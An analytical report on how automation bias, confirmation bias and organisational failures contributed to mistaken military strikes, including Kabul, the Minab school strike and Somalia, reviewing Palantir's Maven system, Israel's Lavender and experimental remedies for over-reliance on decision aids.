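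His diagnosis of confirmation bias fits the evidence better than the alternatives. The intelligence about a Corolla came first, and the analysts interpreted each later sign to match it. Automation bias fits poorly, because the analysts themselves judged Ahmadi and his car to be a threat, and nothing in the published findings suggests that software classified either as one.

Either salience or fear of failing to prevent an attack may explain why those watching the car set aside the late report that the attackers would wait until the next day. A commander who believed the car held a bomb might have attacked it even if he had given the report its full weight, because the attackers could have changed their plans again and observers could have lost track of the car. One analyst told investigators that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily".

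Confirmation bias explains how the analysts read the evidence, but not why nobody had the job of testing whether Ahmadi was an innocent driver. In Articles of War, Krebs welcomes the military's recognition of such biases but warns that the military can also use them to excuse errors. Outsiders have little evidence for judging Said's account, because the full report is secret and the one-page summary he published omits the specific intelligence behind the strike (The Intercept, 2021). The Central Command pages released in 2023 support his diagnosis, but they come from the earlier inquiry and contain many redactions.

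### The limits of evidence from investigated failures

These cases can show that a kind of error occurs, but not how often it occurs. Investigators examined them because civilians or friendly forces had died, and Krebs chose her cases partly because the two militaries had released enough information. She acknowledges that this sample leaves out the causes of successful decisions.

Investigators cannot easily tell whether a bias caused a failure unless they also examine successes. If analysts had interpreted ambiguous signs to fit earlier intelligence in nine out of ten mistaken strikes, but also in nine out of ten correct ones, investigators could not use that habit to tell good decisions from bad ones. Analysts have to interpret new evidence using what they already know, and investigators have no reason to call this confirmation bias when the earlier intelligence is right.

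It is also uncertain which bias explains an error. Krebs attributes parts of the Kabul error to confirmation bias, anchoring, representativeness and availability, but any of the four would lead analysts who expected a car bomb to see one. Investigators cannot rerun the day without the original tip or without the video. The *Vincennes* inquiry came closest to separating what the crew perceived from what happened, because tapes recorded the aircraft's true altitude. But the medical specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and had to infer what the crew had been thinking.

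Hindsight makes the missed evidence look more obvious than it was. Someone who knows that a child was in the courtyard will look for the child and can replay the last two minutes many times, whereas the analysts were looking for a bomber and saw those minutes once. Said acknowledged this when he told reporters, "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks" (quoted in Coffee or Die, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). A fairer test would mix the same video with videos of strikes that had hit real targets, show them all to new analysts who did not know the outcomes, and count how many noticed the child.

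Some of these omissions cannot be excused as apparent only in hindsight. The analysts could have known at the time that a white Corolla was a common car, and the Israeli operators knew that their question about the compound's boundary had not been answered.

Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique" because of the short time and high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that the strike raises questions about the methods of the whole drone programme. People with earlier expectations also misread video in the Uruzgan and Gaza cases, which gives the second view some support. But a few similar failures over 11 years, among a far larger number of strikes, cannot show that the method usually fails.

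The largest gap in the public record concerns the errors that imagery prevented. When a crew sees a child and holds fire, there are no deaths to investigate, and no public count of such cases exists. If video led to five mistaken strikes, the record would contain at most those five, whether video had stopped 50 others or none.

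## AI targeting platforms and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The error was in an old target record, which staff processed with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. In the Kabul and Gaza beach strikes, by contrast, operators had misread people they were watching on video.

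### What Maven does

Maven is the name of both a set of computer-vision programs and the platform that displays their results. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner on Project Maven but left in 2018 after protests, and that the software company Palantir replaced it. Contractors used large amounts of drone video and other images to train the programs to detect objects in new footage. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, shows these detections on one screen with radar, satellite images, text and other data.

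An officer can use the platform to plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for it.

A US official publicly acknowledged that computer vision had helped find targets for particular strikes, apparently the military's first such statement. In late 2024 the military conceded that one of the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In 2026 the deputy defense secretary wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the military's budget.

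The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count of 8 April 2026. The count does not show how many of those targets Maven suggested.

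The available accuracy figures are for the first Maven models, which the military fielded from December 2017, and not for the software that US forces used in Iran eight years later. The early models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). "Accuracy" here could mean the share of real objects that the models found or the share of their detections that were right. A low figure would mean many missed objects in the first case and many false alarms in the second.

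A correct detection can also contribute to a mistaken attack. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. Public information does not show what other evidence the commander had, so the case is not clear evidence of automation bias.

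### How the school stayed on the target list

In September 2026, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation gave Bloomberg the fullest account of the Minab strike. They spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the record. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. These features are far more common at schools than at barracks, so anyone who closely examined even one recent image should have seriously doubted that the site was military. A closer look at existing images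 could have prevented the strike, whereas at Kabul hours of extra video had mostly given analysts more ambiguous signs to misread.

In 2019, one American analyst noticed changes and wrote remarks about them. The system that held those remarks was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. An officer who checked the database would therefore have found the old classification but not the analyst's remarks.

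Former military officials told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that US Central Command had maintained for decades. Reviewers would normally look over such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer satellite images, so this safeguard, like optional vetting, depends on somebody already having a doubt. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison for Minab.

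The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. That time covers preparing the lists, not verifying each site. The officials did not say how long anyone spent on the school, but they did say that the order for a large assault left less time to finalize targets.

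No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The officials cited Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, which had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a specialist would have raised questions about the school, though the team's work included mapping the civilians around a target.

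### What staff expected Maven to catch

The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. It is unclear why they expected this, or whether any of them had handled the Minab file.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contracts specify.

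After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The addition supports the company's position that the earlier version had no such check, but it also suggests that one was technically possible. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Without knowing how many stale records the functions miss, officers cannot judge how reassured to be when no warning appears.

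In March 2026, Albergotti blamed the strike on human error. His sources said that the analysts who compile target lists had failed to recognize subtle changes in satellite images, and had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can examine far more information than people. That may be true of software set to compare images or search the web, but the officials' account suggests that nobody had given Maven that task.

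The two accounts agree that the error began with an outdated record that human analysts had not corrected, but differ on whether trust in Maven then helped the error get through review. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know because they took part in the investigation. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and relied partly on their knowledge of normal practice. All of these sources are anonymous, and some may have a motive to favor one account. Officials can shift some of the blame from their own command to the software, and Palantir has a contract to protect.

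### The inquiries

A preliminary internal review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible for the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

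A separate intelligence review stalled, according to a CNN report that The Jerusalem Post relayed in July in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) gives more detail of the CNN report, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and deserves caution. By its account, within a week the Pentagon completed two phases of damage assessment, which could establish what the missiles hit, but it never authorized a third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would have examined the causes.

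Officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, but said the investigation was still under way. The defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the report's release. By mid-November there was no news of a release.

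In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, as Article 57 requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack and another US strike the same day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The findings are not binding, and the Defense Department declined to comment on them.

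The evidence about the site makes the finding on verification persuasive. If comparing an old and a new satellite image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for 20 people. Planners who had chosen the date of the attack could have found that time for fixed sites, or postponed the sites they had not checked. The finding would hold whether or not the staff had trusted Maven, because it does not depend on why they failed to check.

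### Omission error or failure of organisation

In the student experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, the aid was meant to announce every event and failed to announce six. If Palantir is right that Maven was never designed to detect bad intelligence, Maven did not fail in this way at Minab. Whether people can make an omission error with software that works as its maker intended depends on whether the term requires the software to fail at its task.

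If automation bias means relying on an aid more than its accuracy justifies, staff can show it by trusting software to make a check it never makes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. A program that caught 90 per cent of these and raised no false alarms would leave two stale records among the 982 it did not flag, or about 0.2 per cent. A program that never checks the age of records would leave all 20 among 1,000, or 2 per cent, and the lack of a warning would be no evidence that a record was current. An officer who mistakes the second program for the first will underestimate the risk tenfold. On this definition, Palantir's denial supports the diagnosis of automation bias, because the less the software checked, the less reason anyone had to rely on it. Staff also had better evidence available, since satellite images and public listings showed a school.

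One argument for calling the strike a failure of organisation is that an individual officer may not have known the software's limits. If her trainers or colleagues led her to believe that Maven checked the age of records, she was acting sensibly on false information, not taking a mental shortcut. A pharmacist would not be biased for trusting a drug-interaction check that her employer said the computer performed. Jovchevski and colleagues would also excuse people who had no access to correcting evidence or who had an unreasonable workload. The 2019 remarks were not in the database that informed targeting, staff had more than 1,000 targets to finalize, and the civilian-harm team had no part in the planning. For these reasons, the school could have stayed on the list even if everyone had distrusted the software.

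To decide between these readings, investigators would have to establish what staff would have done without Maven. Trust that the software would warn them caused the omission if staff would otherwise have compared the record with a recent image, but not if they would have passed the file anyway because they were short of time or nobody had the job of checking. Investigators might learn from the platform's logs who had opened which images, and could interview those people to establish what they believed.

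The organisational explanation has better support so far, because the uncorrected record, the isolated note and the missing review all concern the Minab site, whereas the evidence of misplaced trust concerns unnamed staff and targets in general. But an organisation can also cause automation bias in its members, as the US Army seems to have done when it taught Patriot crews to trust their system. If Central Command let its staff misunderstand what Maven checked, and some of them skipped a check as a result, they made omission errors for which the command was largely responsible.

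### Alternatives that a commander never sees

Ranking software can distort a decision even when the commander gives each recommendation the weight it deserves. Suppose software ranks 1,000 sites and displays the top 50. The commander studies all 50, rejects ten and is 95 per cent sure of each of the others, which is what the evidence supports. She never learns that the site ranked 51st has no houses nearby and would have served her purpose as well as one she chose. Her belief that she picked the best targets is therefore unwarranted, even though she did not overvalue any recommendation.

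Ranking can also concentrate mistaken records at the top of a list. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sites are important military targets and are correctly recorded as such. The other 900 are minor or no longer military, but 5 per cent of their records, or 45, wrongly describe them as important. Software that selects every site recorded as important will list 145 sites, and 31 per cent of them will be mistakes, even though only 4.5 per cent of all the records are wrong. A commander who judged the shortlist by the error rate of the whole database would be far too confident in it.

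The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was a high priority for Central Command, and the Minab school's old record still classified it as a Guard facility. After staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, it was among those recommended for the first day. The error in the record was therefore probably part of the reason the site seemed worth attacking early.

Commanders need a shortened list with or without software, because spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites would take 167 hours. Planners who shorten the list by hand also hide alternatives, perhaps for reasons they never write down, whereas software can keep a record of what it left out. The argument against ranking software is strongest when the commander does not know the criteria or cannot easily look at the rest of the list. The public accounts do not show whether either was true of Maven, or that Maven removed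 any safer option at Minab. Developing lower-risk ways to strike was part of the civilian-harm team's work, so the team's absence from the planning may also have left the commander with fewer alternatives.

Most experiments on machine advice would miss this effect because they measure whether people accept a recommendation they can see. Researchers could detect it by having some commanders choose from a full list and others from a ranked shortlist, then comparing the harm their chosen strikes would cause.

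### The dispute over Lavender

In the case of Israel's Lavender system, commanders may have known how often it was wrong. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although a check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

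If the officers' account is right, a 20-second check would have missed most of the errors, because confirming that a target is male does not show whether he was wrongly marked. But commanders who knew about a 10 per cent error rate and accepted it had chosen a low standard of certainty, not misjudged the evidence. That choice is a legal and moral question more than a psychological one. Automation bias would better describe an officer who believed that the 20-second check had verified the name.

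### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven's introduction

The disputes over Minab and Lavender depend on what a few anonymous people said. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis by Shabibi that instead compares counts of strikes and deaths. According to Manson's book, the US military introduced Maven's AI at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

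| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Chance could explain the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. If the published shares represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a difference this large would arise roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

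The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that the US military confirmed or whose reporting Airwars rated as fair. The analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the lower figure for the whole campaign, so it may include less reliable reports. Comparing the two periods can still be sound if the same standard applies to both, unless people on the ground became more likely to report deaths as strikes grew more frequent. The US military's own counts are much lower. In 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* compared an Airwars estimate of 71 to 139 deaths with an official count of two.

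Changes other than Maven could also explain the rise. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. Donald Bolduc, a retired US general, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets had fallen. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes, which Shabibi's analysis acknowledges, could increase both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong.

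The effects are harder to separate because about eight of the 24 months in the "before" period came after the rules had changed, so that period mixes strikes under strict and loose rules. It would be more informative to compare those eight months, which had loose rules and no Maven, with the eight months that followed. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If the military tried Maven in Somalia because it tolerated more mistakes there, that tolerance could also account for some of the harm.

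Maven may still have contributed, even if it never misidentified anyone. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and more strikes will usually kill more civilians unless each strike becomes safer. Detecting a vehicle that would otherwise have gone unnoticed can be enough to lead to an attack, as happened at Barisha. Such harm would be attributable to the system, but not to automation bias.

The analysis finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to those who claim it did, and Palantir offered no figures when it responded that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. However, the data could not have shown a reduction even if there had been one. A toll of 79 would mean that Maven saved lives if the looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, but that it caused additional deaths if they would have led to 60. Distinguishing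 these possibilities would require strike-by-strike records of where commanders used the AI, which the Pentagon rarely discloses.

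## What reduces these errors, and how well

Most remedies for automation bias try to make people check a machine's output more often, or show them when a check is most needed. Several have worked in experiments, though seldom with military users. A remedy that prevents omission errors may do nothing about commission errors, and some remedies make people reject correct advice.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

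People are poor at estimating an aid's reliability from experience, so the simplest remedy is to tell them how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), using a simulated rifle-mounted aid that signals to transponders worn by friendly soldiers and reports "unknown" if none replies. Participants who were told the reliability of the "unknown" reports adjusted their reliance more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying the reliability while a participant was deciding whether to shoot.

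A reliability figure is easy to display, but it holds only in conditions like those in which it was measured. Suppose that when two armies meet in open country, 80 per cent of the people an identification aid labels "unknown" are enemies. In a town, the share would be far lower even if the aid worked perfectly, because most people without transponders there are civilians.

The choice of figure also matters. The statement that the vehicle detector is "95 per cent accurate" is true but will probably mislead an officer. She needs to know how likely a flagged vehicle is to be military, so it is better to tell her that "of 67 flagged vehicles, about 18 are military". Gardony et al. recommend this format because people understand frequencies such as "1 out of 10" better than percentages, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers.

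In the live-fire test reported in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired rifles with an identification aid that was either always reliable or 60 per cent reliable, and the difference in reliability had a significant effect. This result supports giving soldiers a better aid, but does not show whether telling them how reliable their present one is would help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback designed to calibrate people's trust did not improve how accurately they used automated advice.

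### Confidence displays that change with conditions

Showing users a decision aid's current confidence might help them decide which advice to doubt, something its average reliability can't do. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

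The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. However, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many of these pilots made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

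Tatasciore and her colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people how confident software was in its recommendations. In their experiment, 131 students each made 200 choices between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. The software recommended a plan each time and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones. They also took longer over these decisions and found them more demanding.

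The two results may differ because a graph of changing confidence contains more information than two labels, or because the pilots could see whether their response to the ice was working. Tatasciore and colleagues cite other experiments with mixed results. In some, graded alarms worked better than on-off ones, while in others, likelihood ratios and percentages did not improve people's use of an aid.

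A habit of rejecting low-confidence advice would do little damage in targeting when the advice is to attack, because the officer can often wait and look again, but it would be dangerous when the output is a warning. An officer who had learned to ignore everything below 50 per cent might ignore a 30 per cent chance of a child in the courtyard, even though that chance is a strong reason to hold fire. Neither experiment involved people who choose targets.

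### Explaining the machine's reasoning

Designers often propose that software explain its recommendations so that users can find flaws in them. In the same experiment, Tatasciore and her colleagues varied how much of the software's reasoning students could see. The fuller version showed which environmental factors the software had used and their predicted effects on each plan. It made students more accurate and faster, and they found the work easier.

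Users can make more correct decisions overall and still follow more wrong recommendations (commission errors). Suppose an aid is right in 75 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so she decides correctly 75 times. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the correct ones and rejects 13 of the wrong ones. She now decides correctly 85 times, but follows 12 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

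In two earlier studies by members of the same team, explanations helped people accept right advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice, and made them more willing to agree in general. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency increased automation bias. In another experiment, explanations did not lead people to reject more of the wrong advice when the aid was highly reliable, perhaps because they saw little need to read the explanations closely. This last result is the most troubling for armed forces, which would presumably want highly reliable aids.

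An explanation also covers only what the software considered. At Minab, an accurate explanation of why the site ranked highly would have cited the incorrect record that listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

### Training with failures

Being caught out by a software failure may prompt trainees to look for others more effectively than a warning, which is easy to forget. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half of the students also experienced two faults that the aid failed to report.

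In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. It later missed another fault and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Errors by students | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

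Training in which students experienced a failure greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault, although the experiment had only 23 usable participants. By the second missed fault, students who had only received a warning did almost as well, because they had now experienced a failure too. In a targeting cell, the first failure could lead to an attack on the wrong building, so it is much better to experience one in training.

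But students did not learn from the missed alarms to check for wrong diagnoses. An earlier experiment by the same research group found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed, not the aid as a whole. Analysts would therefore need practice with each kind of failure their software can produce, including missed objects, false labels and outdated records.

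More checking would not prevent every error either. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but one kind of training did sharply reduce one kind of error. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, because the test took place on the same day as the training with the aid.

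Failure training takes time, and its designers have to know how the software fails. No published trial comparable to the spacecraft experiment has tested it on targeting staff. The West Point results are only indirect evidence for military education, because the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If an analyst records her own identification before the software's label appears, the label cannot influence her first judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two others with 199 people making decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received suggestions with explanations.

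People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an armed force that bought the interface its users preferred might reject the most effective one. The designs reduced over-reliance more for people who enjoy demanding thought.

Having analysts record an answer before they see the machine's is not enough if they have no way to check which is right. Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard the robot, but they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with, because they had only a fading memory of the image to check. The method should work better when the image stays on the screen. It also records when analysts changed their answers after seeing the machine's, which investigators of the Minab strike would have found useful. However, it requires an extra judgement for every object, which is hard to manage when software flags thousands of them.

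Jovchevski and colleagues propose two related designs to make people think before they accept advice. A reflection machine questions the user about a decision, such as which evidence would count against it. A defeater is information that undermines a recommendation, such as "this record is nine years old". They expect these designs to reduce automation bias, but they base this on philosophical argument rather than a trial. Defeaters seem more promising for targeting because they give the officer information that bears on the target, such as the age of a record. An officer who is answering a reflection machine's question for the fiftieth time that day may do so without thinking.

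### Accountability and second reviewers

In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for other things, such as how quickly they responded, did not have this effect. Formal accountability also failed to help the pilots in the 1998 engine-fire experiment.

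What people are held accountable for therefore seems to matter. A targeting team whose commander asks every evening how many targets it has produced is accountable for its speed. Making the team accountable for accuracy would require someone to find out afterwards what each target really was. Krebs proposes that investigations focus on gaps between what decision-makers expected and what happened, and on problems in how people and machines worked together, even where nobody is legally at fault. Accountability could also backfire if people feared blame enough to keep their doubts out of the file.

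The evidence for adding a second reviewer, a popular safeguard, is discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, although the second student in each pair had other work to do. A reviewer who has not seen the machine's label, and whose only task is to look for evidence that the target is civilian, might do much better. Armed forces should test this arrangement before relying on it.

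### Krebs's proposals for imagery

Krebs suggests several possible ways to counter the influence of drone video but says they need further development. She has not tested them, though some of the experiments on displays are relevant to them.

Krebs's proposal to show the limits of an image could mean shading the streets that a camera has not covered in the last ten minutes, or noting on the display that an infrared sensor cannot show a red cross. No experiment has tested this on drone video in the form she suggests. The icing experiment gives it some indirect support, since information about an aid's changing limits improved the pilots' decisions. A fixed caption such as "this camera cannot see indoors" would probably do less, because viewers would soon stop reading it. At Kabul, it would have been useful to tell viewers that trees and an overhang were hiding part of the courtyard at that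 moment.

Krebs also proposes that analysts' disagreements about an image be reported to the decision-maker. In Uruzgan, the word "adolescents" concealed a dispute between the analysts and the drone crew. A message that read "two analysts see children, the crew does not" would have shown the commander that the video could not settle whether children were present. This proposal is also untested. It would lengthen messages only slightly, but commanders might start to ignore disagreements if analysts reported every trivial one.

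The proposal to make non-visual information as prominent as video has come closest to being tested. In the experiment by Jei and colleagues, cues for overlooked changes improved military students' scores, but the improvement was significant only for students who had the cues in their second trial. This would be expected if practice and the cues both raise scores, because the two effects add up when the cues come second and offset each other when they come first. The average over both orders is the fairer measure, and it favoured the cues. The researchers still recommend another experiment with separate groups to rule out the effect of practice.

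Jei and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues that compared two tools for highlighting objects in military intelligence images. One highlighted every person and vehicle, while the other highlighted only the most relevant objects, including easily missed ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential objects better with the selective tool, although it marked fewer objects.

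In both experiments the designers knew in advance what was important. Software in a real command post would have to work that out, and its users might assume they could safely ignore anything it had not marked. The functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab carry the same risk. Neither experiment tested whether a written report can compete with live video. A simpler measure, which Krebs also recommends, is an operating procedure that requires staff to compare video with other sources before an attack. It relies less on attention, but a hurried team could still record the comparison as done without reading the report.

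### Which checks would change the probability

The hypothetical vehicle detector flags 67 of 1,000 vehicles, and 18 of those 67 are military, so a flag is right about 27 per cent of the time. Telling the officer this would correct her beliefs but would not change the figure. Training on the detector's failures and accountability would not change it either, unless they led somebody to collect more evidence.

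A confidence display could separate more reliable flags from less reliable ones. Suppose it rates 30 of the flags as high-confidence, and 15 of those vehicles are military, compared with only three of the other 37. A high-confidence flag would then be right half the time and a low-confidence one about 8 per cent of the time. The display would help the officer decide where to send a second sensor first, but a high-confidence flag alone would not justify an attack.

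The value of a further check depends on how differently it treats military and civilian vehicles that the detector has already flagged.

| Check on a flagged vehicle | Assumed share of right flags confirmed | Assumed share of false flags confirmed | Probability of a military vehicle if confirmed | Probability if not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader who has seen the label | 98% | 90% | 29% | 7% |
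| Reader who judges the image before seeing the label | 85% | 30% | 51% | 7% |
| Second sensor with independent errors | 90% | 5% | 87% | 4% |

The second reader who has seen the label would confirm about 62 of the 67 flags. An officer told that two people or systems agreed on 62 vehicles would feel reassured, yet only about 18 of them would be military. This reader's agreement is almost no evidence that a vehicle is military, but her rare dissent lowers the probability from 27 to 7 per cent. That is the best argument for Krebs's proposal about disagreements, because a procedure that passes on only the final verdict leaves out her dissent, the most informative thing such a reviewer can provide.

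Hiding the label makes the same image more useful in this example because the reader is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. There would be no improvement if she made those mistakes anyway. None of these checks can show whether a vehicle with military markings is an ambulance, so a high probability in the table does not establish that an attack would be lawful.

### Speed and algorithm aversion

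If a second sensor needed five minutes for each flagged vehicle, examining all 67 would take more than five and a half hours, and many would have left the road by then. Staff can reduce the delay by first checking the vehicles they are most likely to attack. The same delay matters much less in deliberate targeting of buildings, because they stay in place.

Software can also free enough staff to check targets independently. Kahn and colleagues cite an exercise-based comparison in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. At the rate of the first weeks of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, a ten-minute independent check of each target would take 57 hours of work a day. Seven or eight analysts could do that in a normal shift, so an armed force that cannot spare them has chosen to use all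 of the saved labour for speed.

Stricter checking also misses real targets. If the officer attacked only vehicles that the second sensor confirmed, the civilian vehicles among her targets would fall from 49 to two or three, but she would also lose about two of the 18 military ones. Requiring a third independent sensor with the same error rates would remove nearly all of the remaining civilian vehicles, but lose one or two more military ones. The second sensor is clearly worthwhile in this example. Whether a third is worthwhile depends on what the additional military vehicles would do if they escaped.

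Seeing an aid make mistakes can also cause algorithm aversion, in which people distrust even a reliable aid. This happened to students in Dzindolet's experiments unless they knew why the aid might err, and many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting labels after one error. Trainers who expose people to failures should therefore explain what caused them. An analyst who is told that the software confuses pipes with launchers in images from above has a reason to check that kind of label. If she is told only that it makes mistakes, she may ignore it altogether, including when it correctly reports a playground.

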